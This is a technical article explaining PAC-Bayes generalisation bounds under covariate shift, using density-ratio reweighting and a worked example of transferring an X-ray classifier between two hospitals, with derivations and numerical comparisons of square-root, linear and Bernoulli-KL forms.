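# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds under distribution shift with density-ratio reweighting

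## Source and target data, and the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound

A PAC-Bayes bound is a high-probability upper limit on the error of a randomised predictor, which draws a model at random from a probability distribution over models for each prediction. The limit is computable from the training data alone. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term Leslie Valiant coined in 1984, and "Bayes" refers to the prior and posterior distributions in the formula. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, traces the idea to a 1997 paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson and to theorems that David McAllester proved in 1998 and 1999.

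The standard theorems assume that the training data come from the same distribution as the cases on which the predictor will later be used. In practice the two distributions often differ, which is called distribution shift. Density-ratio reweighting can preserve the guarantee under one kind of shift by weighting each training example according to how common such examples are in use relative to the training data. The ordinary bound and its proof show what must change under this kind of shift.

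### One hospital's labels, another hospital's patients

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on a large archive of chest X-rays, each with a radiologist's diagnosis. A second hospital wants to use the classifier and has plenty of X-rays of its own patients, but no recorded diagnoses for them. How often will the classifier be wrong there? *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) gives transfer between hospitals as an example of a task on which machine learning often fails, and adds that in medicine people would require a performance guarantee before any meaningful deployment.

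Each example is a pair $z = (x, y)$ of an input $x$ (an X-ray) and its label $y$ (the diagnosis). The source distribution $S$ describes the first hospital's data, and the target distribution $T$ describes data from the second hospital, where the predictor will be used. The first hospital supplies $n$ labelled examples drawn independently from $S$, and the second supplies $m$ inputs from $T$ without labels. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) studies this set-up, usually called unsupervised domain adaptation.

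Whether the problem can be solved depends largely on which data are available. Feng and Tian (2024) go through the cases in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning. With enough labelled target data, one can simply learn from the target. Labelled source data plus unlabelled target inputs are enough in many cases. With labelled source data and nothing from the target, there is in general no solution. They give an exception: if a linear model with the same coefficients is correct for both source and target, fitting it to source data alone is enough to predict well on the target. This exception covers learning a good model but not knowing how often a classifier will err, because even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes on some kinds of input than on others, and its overall error depends on how often each kind occurs.

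The loss $\ell(h, z)$ measures how badly a model $h$ does on an example $z$. Throughout, it lies between 0 and 1; the simplest choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss, and there is one risk for each distribution:

$$R_S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim S}[\ell(h, z)], \qquad R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim T}[\ell(h, z)].$$

With the 0–1 loss, these are the error rates at the first and second hospital. The second hospital cares about the target risk $R_T$. What the engineers can compute is the empirical source risk, the average loss on the labelled sample,

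$$\hat R_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h, z_i).$$

The archive can tell us about the new patients only if the two hospitals are related in some way. The usual assumptions are covariate shift and overlap. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not, so $T(y \mid x) = S(y \mid x)$. The second hospital may see older and sicker people, but an X-ray of a given appearance goes with pneumonia equally often in both places. Overlap means that every region with target probability also has source probability, so any kind of X-ray that appears at the second hospital can also appear at the first. Breitholtz and Johansson call these strong assumptions and note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift. Such a test would need target labels, which are not available here.

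Given overlap, the density ratio, or weight, is

$$w(x) = \frac{dT}{dS}(x),$$

which for inputs of finitely many kinds is just the target probability of $x$ divided by its source probability. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, state the general definition: overlap makes $T$ absolutely continuous with respect to $S$, and the Radon–Nikodym theorem then guarantees that the ratio exists and is unique, except on a set of source probability zero. Its average under $S$ is always 1. Strictly, the ratio should compare pairs $(x, y)$. Under covariate shift, though, the two label probabilities are equal and cancel, as Feng and Tian show, which leaves a ratio of inputs only. This cancellation is what makes the unlabelled X-rays from the second hospital useful. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed weighting by this ratio in 2000, and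 *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) still describes it as a widely adopted strategy.

### From one model to a distribution over models

For a single model chosen in advance, bounding the source risk is easy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, gives with probability at least $1 - \delta$

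$$R_S(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the added term is 0.012. But engineers don't choose a model in advance. They pick the one that fits the data best, which favours models whose error on this sample is low by chance. If there are $M$ candidates, one can apply the inequality to all of them and add up the failure probabilities, which replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(M/\delta)$. This works for a hundred candidates, but $M$ is about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ for a small neural network that reads images of 100 by 100 pixels and whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$. Alquier uses this case to show that the resulting bound on the error rate is far above 1. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is no lower than the largest possible loss and so gives no information about the model.

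PAC-Bayes theory replaces the count of models by a measure of how much the data have changed the choice among them. The prior $\pi$ is a distribution over models that someone fixes without the data used to compute the bound. The posterior $\rho$ is a second distribution, free to depend on the data in any way. Neither has to be "Bayesian" in the strict sense; $\rho$ need not come from Bayes' rule, and a prior that fits the world badly makes the bound loose but not false. The risk of the posterior is the average risk of the models in it,

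$$R_S(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho}[R_S(h)],$$

with $R_T(\rho)$ and $\hat R_S(\rho)$ defined in the same way. This average is the expected loss of the randomised predictor, often under the name of Gibbs risk. Many people would rather deploy a fixed rule than a random one. For the majority vote of the models, Germain and colleagues recall a simple argument: when the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the posterior must be wrong on it too, so the error of the vote is at most twice the Gibbs risk.

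The KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho}\left[\ln \frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two coincide and infinite if the posterior uses models that the prior ruled out. If the prior is uniform over $M$ models and the posterior sits on one of them, the divergence is $\ln M$, which matches the counting argument. If the posterior spreads evenly over $K$ of the $M$ models, the divergence is only $\ln(M/K)$, so it is smaller for a learner who finds many models that do about equally well than for one who picks the single best. For models with a vector of real-valued weights, the prior and posterior can be bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions of unit variance, with the prior centred at zero and the posterior at a vector $v$. The divergence is then $\|v\|^2/2$. The example below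 uses a value of 50, which means that training has moved the centre by a distance of 10.

### The square-root bound and the Bernoulli-KL bound

The best-known form of the theorem is the one that McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, proved. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of $n$ independent examples from $S$, every posterior $\rho$ satisfies

$$R_S(\rho) \le \hat R_S(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln n + 2}{2n - 1}}.$$

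The square root is the complexity term, which depends on the KL divergence, the confidence level and the sample size. The bound holds for every posterior at once, on the same event, so the engineers may train however they like, compare a thousand posteriors and report the smallest bound without further correction.

Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, gives a tighter version. It measures the gap between empirical and true risk by the KL divergence between two coin flips, one landing heads with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$:

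$$\mathrm{kl}(p \,\|\, q) = p\,\big(\ln p - \ln q\big) + (1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\big).$$

For $n \ge 8$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and again for every $\rho$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_S(\rho) \,\big\|\, R_S(\rho)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}.$$

This inequality limits the risk to the largest $q$ that keeps the left side below the right when $p$ is the empirical risk, and a computer can find that $q$ quickly by bisection. Alternatively, Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(p \,\|\, q) \ge 2(p-q)^2$, turns the statement back into a square-root bound, with slightly better constants than McAllester's. But this loses most of the Bernoulli-KL bound's advantage, which is greatest when the empirical risk is small. At an empirical risk of zero, with a divergence of 50, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, McAllester's formula gives 0.057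 and the Bernoulli-KL bound about 0.006. The Bernoulli-KL bound's excess over the empirical risk shrinks like $1/n$ when the empirical risk is zero and like $1/\sqrt{n}$ otherwise. Maurer's form is still a standard starting point, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) credits it with tightening McAllester's theorem.

A looser relative turns up often in work on distribution shift, because it is linear in both the empirical risk and the divergence. Breitholtz and Johansson use it in this form, for any fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

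$$R_S(\rho) \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\hat R_S(\rho) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)n}.$$

The user must choose $\gamma$ before seeing the data, or try $k$ values and replace $\delta$ by $\delta/k$. The benefit is an explicit formula for the posterior that minimises the right side. This Gibbs posterior is obtained by multiplying the prior probability of each model by $e^{-\lambda \hat R_S(h)}$, here with $\lambda = 2(1-\gamma)n$, and rescaling so that the total is 1. It shifts probability towards models with low empirical risk, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the shift stronger.

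### Why the bounds hold

All of these bounds follow from the same scheme, which uses a function $\varphi(h)$ that is large when a model's empirical source risk is far from its true source risk. Maurer's bound uses $\varphi(h) = n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h) \,\|\, R_S(h))$.

The obstacle is that the posterior depends on the data, so that an average over $\rho$ mixes two sources of randomness. A change of measure removes it. Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan showed that for every $\rho$

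$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho}[\varphi(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big].$$

On the right, the average runs over the prior, which has nothing to do with the data, and the KL divergence is the price of the exchange. The proof takes one line. Let $\pi_\varphi$ be the distribution proportional to $e^{\varphi(h)}\pi(h)$. Writing out the definition of the divergence gives

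$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi_\varphi) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) - \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho}[\varphi(h)] + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[e^{\varphi(h)}\big],$$

and a KL divergence is never negative. Since this is true for all $\rho$ whatever the sample, it is also where the freedom to pick the posterior afterwards comes from.

Next comes the exponential moment, the expected value of $e^{\varphi(h)}$ over samples. Take one model $h$, fixed before the sample. Its $n$ losses are independent numbers in $[0,1]$, each with mean $R_S(h)$. Maurer proves that for such numbers

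$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}\Big[e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h) \,\|\, R_S(h))}\Big] \le 2\sqrt{n}.$$

He first shows, using convexity, that swapping each loss for a coin flip with the same mean $\mu$ can only make the left side larger. For coin flips there is a neat cancellation. If $k$ of the $n$ flips come up 1, the exponential has $\mu^k(1-\mu)^{n-k}$ in its denominator, and the probability of seeing $k$ ones has exactly the same factor in its numerator. The unknown mean drops out. What remains is

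$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{n-k},$$

a number that depends only on $n$, and Stirling's approximation for factorials shows that it is at most $2\sqrt{n}$ once $n$ reaches 8. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, one may average over models and over samples in either order, so the prior average $\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}[e^{\varphi(h)}]$ also has expectation at most $2\sqrt{n}$.

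Markov's inequality finishes the argument. A non-negative random quantity exceeds its expectation divided by $\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ the prior average is no larger than $2\sqrt{n}/\delta$, and substituting this into the change of measure gives, for every $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \rho}\big[n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h) \,\|\, R_S(h))\big] \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln\frac{2\sqrt{n}}{\delta}.$$

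The function kl is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the average risks is at most its average value. Dividing by $n$ gives the theorem. Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step of the proof. He also shows that for coin flips the exponential moment is at least $\sqrt{n}$, so removing the $\ln\sqrt{n}$ from the bound would require a different proof method.

The other bounds differ only in the choice of $\varphi$. McAllester sets $\varphi$ to $(2n-1)$ times the squared gap between empirical and true risk and shows that its exponential moment is at most $4n$. The "+2" in the formula comes from rounding up $\ln 4$. Alquier sets $\varphi$ to $\lambda$ times the gap, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the exponential moment by $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$, which gives another linear bound.

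The proof needs the data and the deployment to share a distribution only when it bounds the exponential moment. The other steps don't need this assumption, because the change of measure concerns only distributions over models and Markov's inequality holds for any non-negative quantity. To bound the exponential moment, the sample average has to concentrate around the risk that appears in the theorem, and it concentrates around the expected loss under the distribution that produced the sample, which is $R_S(h)$. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) names independent sampling from one data distribution as the key assumption behind PAC-Bayes bounds.

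The step fails when $R_T(h)$ replaces $R_S(h)$. By convexity, the exponential moment is then at least $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(R_S(h) \,\|\, R_T(h))}$, which grows exponentially with the sample size unless the two risks are equal. For a model with a source risk of 0.095 and a target risk of 0.24, and with 10,000 examples, it is at least about $e^{700}$. If the distributions matched, it would be at most 200. The bound therefore needs a sample average whose expectation is the target risk, which we can get by multiplying each source loss by $w(x)$.

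### A bound of 0.152 and an error rate of 0.24

A small example with the same two risks shows the failure. The X-rays fall into three regions: outpatients, patients on the wards and patients in intensive care. The first hospital sees mostly outpatients, while half of the X-rays at the second come from intensive care. Within each region the classifier has the same error rate at both hospitals, as covariate shift implies if the images within a region are alike. Every region has positive source probability, so overlap also holds.

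| Region | Source probability | Target probability | Weight $w$ | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Wards | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Intensive care | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.40 |

The source risk is $0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.095$. The target risk of the same classifier is $0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.24$, about two and a half times as high.

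Let the first hospital have $n = 10{,}000$ labelled X-rays, let the KL divergence be 50 and let $\delta = 0.05$. Suppose also that the empirical source risk comes out at exactly 0.095. McAllester's complexity term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{50 + 3.00 + 9.21 + 2}{19{,}999}} \approx 0.057,$$

so the ordinary bound is about 0.152. As a statement about the first hospital this is correct, and not even very loose. Someone who read it as a limit on the error at the second hospital would be wrong by almost nine percentage points, and on the unsafe side.

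Tightening the bound moves it further below the target risk of 0.24, because it moves closer to the source risk. The Bernoulli-KL bound is 0.149 using Pinsker's inequality and about 0.130 when kl is inverted directly. With a million X-rays and the same divergence, McAllester's bound falls to 0.101. Testing a single model with the same error rates on 10,000 fresh X-rays from the first hospital would give a limit of 0.107 by Hoeffding's inequality. McAllester's bound would exceed 0.24 with fewer than about 1,500 labelled examples, but only because a small sample makes it loose, and a slightly larger shift would push the target risk above it again.

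The archive does contain the relevant evidence. About 1,000 of its 10,000 X-rays come from intensive care, and the classifier gets about 400 of them wrong. The plain average counts each of those errors once, but each should count five times to reflect the second hospital's mix of patients.

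## The bound when the density ratio is known

After multiplying each source loss by $w(x)$, the engineers can rescale the weighted losses and apply the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorems. The rescaling multiplies the complexity term by the largest weight. This argument assumes that the engineers know the ratio $w$ exactly. Survey statisticians sometimes know their ratio exactly because they chose the sampling rate for each group. Breitholtz and Johansson also knew theirs, because they made their source and target data by mixing image collections in fixed proportions. Two real hospitals would have to estimate the ratio, and the estimation error would add another term to the bound.

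### The reweighting identity

For inputs and labels of finitely many kinds, the target risk of a model is a sum over all pairs. Multiplying and dividing each term by the pair's source probability gives

$$R_T(h) = \sum_{x,y} T(x,y)\,\ell(h,(x,y)) = \sum_{x,y} S(x,y)\,\frac{T(x,y)}{S(x,y)}\,\ell(h,(x,y)),$$

and the right side is an expectation under $S$. The division needs overlap. If the first hospital had no intensive care unit, those X-rays would have source probability zero and would drop out of any average over the source. In the example from the two hospitals, the weighted expectation would then be 0.04, which is what outpatients and wards contribute, while the target risk would still be 0.24.

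Under covariate shift the label probabilities in this ratio cancel and leave only $w(x)$, so

$$R_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim S}\big[w(x)\,\ell(h,(x,y))\big].$$

Enabe and Provasi prove the identity for general distributions. Their version uses the density ratio of whole examples and requires only overlap, so it still holds when the label probabilities change. The simpler weight $w(x)$ also requires the covariate shift assumption. If the second hospital's radiologists used a stricter definition of pneumonia, $w(x)$ would be the wrong weight even if the engineers knew both input distributions exactly.

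The sample version of the right side is the weighted empirical risk,

$$\hat R_w(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(h, z_i).$$

For any model fixed before the sample, its expectation is exactly $R_T(h)$.

This method is called importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied it to covariate shift by weighting each observation's log-likelihood when fitting a parametric model. The paper shows that in large samples the density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the true relation between inputs and labels. If the model is correct, equal weights are best. At moderate sample sizes the best weights lie between the two, and Shimodaira selects them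 with an information criterion that estimates the expected loss. These results concern fitting a model. There is less freedom to choose the weights when bounding the error rate, because an average with weights other than the density ratio generally has an expectation different from the target risk, and the bound must then cover the difference.

The archive in the example holds 7,000 outpatient X-rays with 350 errors, 2,000 ward X-rays with 200 errors and 1,000 intensive-care X-rays with 400 errors. The weights are $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.286$, $1.5$ and $5$, so

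$$\hat R_w = \frac{0.286 \times 350 + 1.5 \times 200 + 5 \times 400}{10{,}000} = \frac{100 + 300 + 2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 0.24,$$

which is the target risk. Intensive care accounts for 42% of the errors in the archive and for 83% of the weighted total.

### Dividing by the largest weight and multiplying back

The weighted average estimates the right quantity, but it comes from a finite sample, and the engineers chose the posterior after seeing that sample. A PAC-Bayes theorem has to cover the gap. The simplest way is to treat the product

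$$\ell_w(h,z) = w(x)\,\ell(h,z)$$

as a new loss. Nothing else in the learning problem changes. The sample still comes from $S$, and the prior and the models are the same as before.

The range of the loss does change. Write $B$ for the largest weight, the supremum of $w(x)$ over inputs with source probability. The new loss lies between 0 and $B$, but the ordinary theorems require a loss between 0 and 1. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore divide by $B$. The loss $\ell_w/B$ lies in $[0,1]$, its expectation under $S$ is $R_T(h)/B$ by the reweighting identity, and its average on the sample is $\hat R_w(h)/B$. The sample average now concentrates around its own expectation, which is what the exponential-moment step of the proof needs. McAllester's square-root theorem gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every posterior $\rho$,

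$$\frac{R_T(\rho)}{B} \le \frac{\hat R_w(\rho)}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln n + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

Multiplying by $B$ returns the statement to the scale of the original loss:

$$R_T(\rho) \le \hat R_w(\rho) + B\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln n + 2}{2n-1}}.$$

The factor $B$ cancels from both risks and remains on the complexity term. In the example $B = 5$, so the complexity term grows from 0.057 to 0.283 and the bound is about 0.52. The bound holds, since the true target risk is 0.24, but if there are only two possible diagnoses it is also above the 0.5 risk of a coin toss. With a million X-rays and the same divergence, the weighted bound falls to 0.269, close to the target risk, whereas the ordinary bound falls to 0.101, below the target risk.

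The proof requires $w$ and $B$ to be fixed without using the labelled sample that enters the bound, although Enabe and Provasi point out that a ratio built from separate data is acceptable. $B$ is the largest possible weight, which may exceed the largest weight in the archive, since a rare kind of patient missing from the archive could have a larger one. $B$ is at least 1, because the weights average 1 under $S$, and it equals 1 only when the input distributions are the same.

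A finite $B$ may not exist. Suppose the input is a single number, normally distributed with unit variance, whose mean is 0 under the source and $c > 0$ under the target. The ratio is then $w(x) = e^{cx - c^2/2}$, which grows without limit as $x$ increases, so the bound is infinite. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* observes that much of the existing work assumes either a bounded ratio or exact knowledge of an unbounded one. Some bounds replace the largest weight with a milder measure of how much the weights vary.

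### The linear and Bernoulli-KL forms

The same division works for the other PAC-Bayes theorems. Breitholtz and Johansson state the result for the linear bound. For any fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$R_T(\rho) \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\hat R_w(\rho) + B\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)n}.$$

This is their importance-weighted corollary. The underlying theorem comes from *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013), which keeps the range of the loss in the formula as an explicit constant because rescaling every loss to $[0,1]$ obscures how much the choice of range matters. Setting that constant to $B$ gives the corollary directly. The tutorial's practical advice amounts, in the present notation, to never taking $\gamma$ above 0.95, which can raise the bound by a factor of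 at most 20/19.

In the Bernoulli-KL form the division stays inside the formula:

$$\mathrm{kl}\!\left(\frac{\hat R_w(\rho)}{B} \,\Big\|\, \frac{R_T(\rho)}{B}\right) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}.$$

Inverting kl as before and multiplying the result by $B$ gives the bound on the target risk. Even if the original loss is always 0 or 1, the weighted and rescaled loss can take values in between. In the example, its values are 0, 0.057, 0.3 and 1. Maurer's theorem still applies because its proof covers any loss in $[0,1]$.

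With 10,000 examples, a divergence of 50 and $\delta = 0.05$, the three forms give these values:

| Form | Unweighted, limits the source risk (0.095) | Weighted, limits the target risk (0.24) |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.152 | 0.523 |
| Linear, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 0.135 | 0.383 |
| Bernoulli-KL | 0.130 | 0.373 |

The choice of form made little difference to the unweighted bound. With the weights, it decides whether the engineers can promise 37% or only 52%. The reason is that dividing by $B$ moves the empirical risk from 0.24 to 0.048, and the Bernoulli-KL bound is at its best near zero. Alquier gives a simple upper limit on the inversion of kl, due to Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin, that makes the dependence on $B$ visible. Writing $K$ for the right side of the Bernoulli-KL inequality and applying their limit to the rescaled loss,

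$$R_T(\rho) \le \hat R_w(\rho) + \sqrt{2B\,\hat R_w(\rho)\,K} + 2BK.$$

The middle term usually dominates in large samples and grows like $\sqrt{B}$. The last term grows like $B$ but shrinks like $1/n$. In the linear form, $B$ multiplies the complexity term for fixed $\gamma$, but adjusting $\gamma$ to $B$ reduces the growth to roughly $\sqrt{B}$ in large samples.

To bring the complexity term of the square-root bound back to its unweighted value, the first hospital needs roughly $B^2$ times as many labelled examples. In the example, this is 250,000 X-rays instead of 10,000, which gives a term of 0.058. For the middle term above, $B$ times as many are enough at a given weighted risk.

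### A theorem without the factor B

Some statements of the weighted bound contain no $B$. With the true ratio, the fixed-sample theorem of Enabe and Provasi is

$$R_T(\rho) \le \hat R_w(\rho) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln n + 2}{2n-1}},$$

under the assumption that $0 \le w(x)\,\ell(h,z) \le 1$ for every model and every example. The theorem is correct, but a reader who copies the formula and overlooks the assumption would report 0.297 for the second hospital, and the assumption fails there because an error in intensive care has a weighted loss of 5.

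For the 0–1 loss the assumption is very restrictive, because it requires $w(x) \le 1$ wherever some model can make a mistake. The weights average 1 under the source, so they can stay at or below 1 everywhere only if they all equal 1, which means there is no shift. If there is a shift, the assumption holds only if no model errs on the inputs that are more common under the target than under the source. Dividing the loss by $B$ beforehand satisfies the assumption, but the theorem then bounds $R_T(\rho)/B$, and we have to multiply by $B$ to get a bound on $R_T(\rho)$.

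The figure of 0.297 is above the target risk of 0.24 only by luck, as another choice of models shows. Suppose the prior is uniform over $e^{50}$ models, each with the error rates of the example and each making its errors independently of the others, and the engineers pick the model with the lowest weighted empirical risk. The KL divergence is still 50. The weighted loss has a standard deviation of about 1, so its average over 10,000 X-rays has a standard deviation of about 0.01. With so many models, the lowest weighted empirical risk is roughly 0.09 below the true risk, at about 0.15. Adding 0.057 gives 0.207, which is below the target risk of 0.24, while adding 0.283 gives 0.433, which is above it.

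### Training with the bound

All these bounds hold for every posterior at once, so the engineers can look for the posterior that makes the right side smallest. In the linear form the answer is again a Gibbs posterior, now with the weighted empirical risk in its exponent. Multiplying the corollary by $\gamma$ and dropping the part that does not involve $\rho$ leaves the objective

$$J(\rho) = \hat R_w(\rho) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \lambda = \frac{2(1-\gamma)n}{B}.$$

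The objective favours posteriors that have low weighted error and stay close to the prior. Enabe and Provasi derive an objective of the same form from the square-root bound. They use the inequality $\sqrt{u} \le \eta u + 1/(4\eta)$, which holds for any $\eta > 0$, to replace the square root with a term linear in the divergence. With the factor $B$ restored, this gives $\lambda = (2n-1)/(\eta B)$.

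The minimiser follows from the identity that proved the change of measure for the ordinary bound. Define the weighted Gibbs posterior and its normalising constant by

$$\rho^*(h) = \frac{\pi(h)\,e^{-\lambda \hat R_w(h)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\big[e^{-\lambda \hat R_w(h)}\big].$$

Writing out the divergence between any posterior $\rho$ and $\rho^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho^*) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \lambda \hat R_w(\rho) + \ln Z,$$

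and after division by $\lambda$,

$$J(\rho) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho^*) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln Z.$$

The last term does not depend on $\rho$, and the KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So $\rho^*$ is the unique minimiser, and any other posterior $\rho$ raises the objective by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho^*)/\lambda$.

The weights change which models this posterior favours, and $B$ changes how strongly. Suppose the classifier in the example has a rival with equal prior probability that errs on 7% of outpatients, 12% of ward patients and 30% of intensive-care patients. The rival is slightly worse at the first hospital, with a source risk of 0.103 against 0.095, and better at the second, with a target risk of 0.20 against 0.24. Suppose also that the empirical risks equal these values, with $\gamma = 0.8$ and $n = 10{,}000$. Without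 weights, $\lambda$ is 4,000 and the ordinary Gibbs posterior makes the original classifier $e^{32}$ times as probable as the rival. With weights, $\lambda$ is 800 and the rival becomes $e^{32}$ times as probable as the original. With weights but $\lambda$ still at 4,000, the factor would be $e^{160}$. The smaller exponent allows for the large changes in $\hat R_w$ that a few heavily weighted examples can cause by chance.

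For a neural network nobody can compute $Z$, so a common substitute is the unit-variance Gaussian posterior centred at a vector $v$. With its divergence of $\|v\|^2/2$ from a prior centred at zero, the objective becomes

$$\hat R_w(\rho) + \frac{B\,\|v\|^2}{4(1-\gamma)n}.$$

This is weighted training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The penalty is $B$ times as large as it would be without the shift.

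The choice of $\gamma$ remains. In the example, trying nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, with $\delta/9$ in place of $\delta$, raises the best linear bound only from 0.383 to 0.386. Alternatively, a single theorem can cover all values simultaneously. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) notes that Maurer's theorem behaves like a linear bound that holds for every parameter value simultaneously, with a small additional logarithmic term. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) derives a linear-type bound of this kind from the Bernoulli-KL theorem and suggests alternating between computing the Gibbs posterior for the current $\lambda$ and the best $\lambda$ for that posterior. Replacing $\ln(1/\delta)$ by $\ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)$ in the weighted corollary makes it hold for all $\gamma$ simultaneously, and the best $\gamma$ then gives 0.391. Engineers who train this way would do better to report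 the Bernoulli-KL value for the final posterior, 0.373 in the example, since that bound also holds for every posterior.

### Two changes of measure

Enabe and Provasi point out that the weighted Gibbs posterior involves two changes of measure, one over the data and one over the predictors. The ratio $w = dT/dS$ turns an expectation under the source into one under the target, and the ratio $d\rho/d\pi$ turns the prior into the posterior. The two changes are easy to combine because $w$ is the same for every model and the prior is the same for every sample.

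The density ratios over patients and over predictors affect the bound very differently. In the example, a density ratio of 5 over patients multiplies the whole square-root term by 5. Choosing one model out of $e^{50}$ means a density ratio of $e^{50}$ over predictors, but this adds only 50 to the numerator under the root. In the proof, the weight $w(x)$ multiplies individual losses in the sample average, so a large weight lets a single X-ray change the average a lot. The ratio $d\rho/d\pi$ doesn't multiply anything in the sample. It enters through the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which uses only the average of its logarithm, the KL divergence.

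One could instead apply the same inequality to the data, leaving the examples unweighted. The bound would then include a penalty of $\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S)$, the average of $\log w$ under $T$, which is fixed for a given pair of hospitals. Because the unweighted sample average would not correct for the shift, a gap between the bound and the target risk would generally remain however many X-rays the first hospital labelled. With a weight on each example, the gap closes as $n$ grows, at a speed that depends on $B$. The engineers can keep the KL divergence between $\rho$ and $\pi$ small by training less aggressively or by starting from a better prior, but $B$ depends only on which patients the two hospitals treat.

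## Large weights and how to limit their cost

$B$ can be infinite even when the two populations differ only slightly. The scaled bounds are then vacuous, although the weighted empirical risk may still be quite precise. Its precision depends more on the average squared weight than on the largest weight, and several bounds use this. Other methods shrink the large weights first, which introduces a bias that the bound must then account for.

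### An unbounded ratio with a finite second moment

In the earlier example, the input is normally distributed with unit variance, and its mean moves from 0 under the source to $\mu > 0$ under the target. The weight $w(x) = e^{\mu x - \mu^2/2}$ has no upper limit, but at $\mu = 0.5$ fewer than 3 source inputs in 10,000 have a weight above 5.

The second moment of the weights, their average square, gives a fairer picture. For a standard normal $x$ the expectation of $e^{tx}$ is $e^{t^2/2}$, so

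$$\mathbb{E}_S[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{2\mu x - \mu^2}\big] = e^{2\mu^2 - \mu^2} = e^{\mu^2}.$$

The second moment $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ is finite for every $\mu$, and only 1.28 at $\mu = 0.5$. Enabe and Provasi prove that the variance of the weighted loss $w\ell$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ when losses lie between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the weighted empirical risk is therefore at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]/n}$, however large any single weight is.

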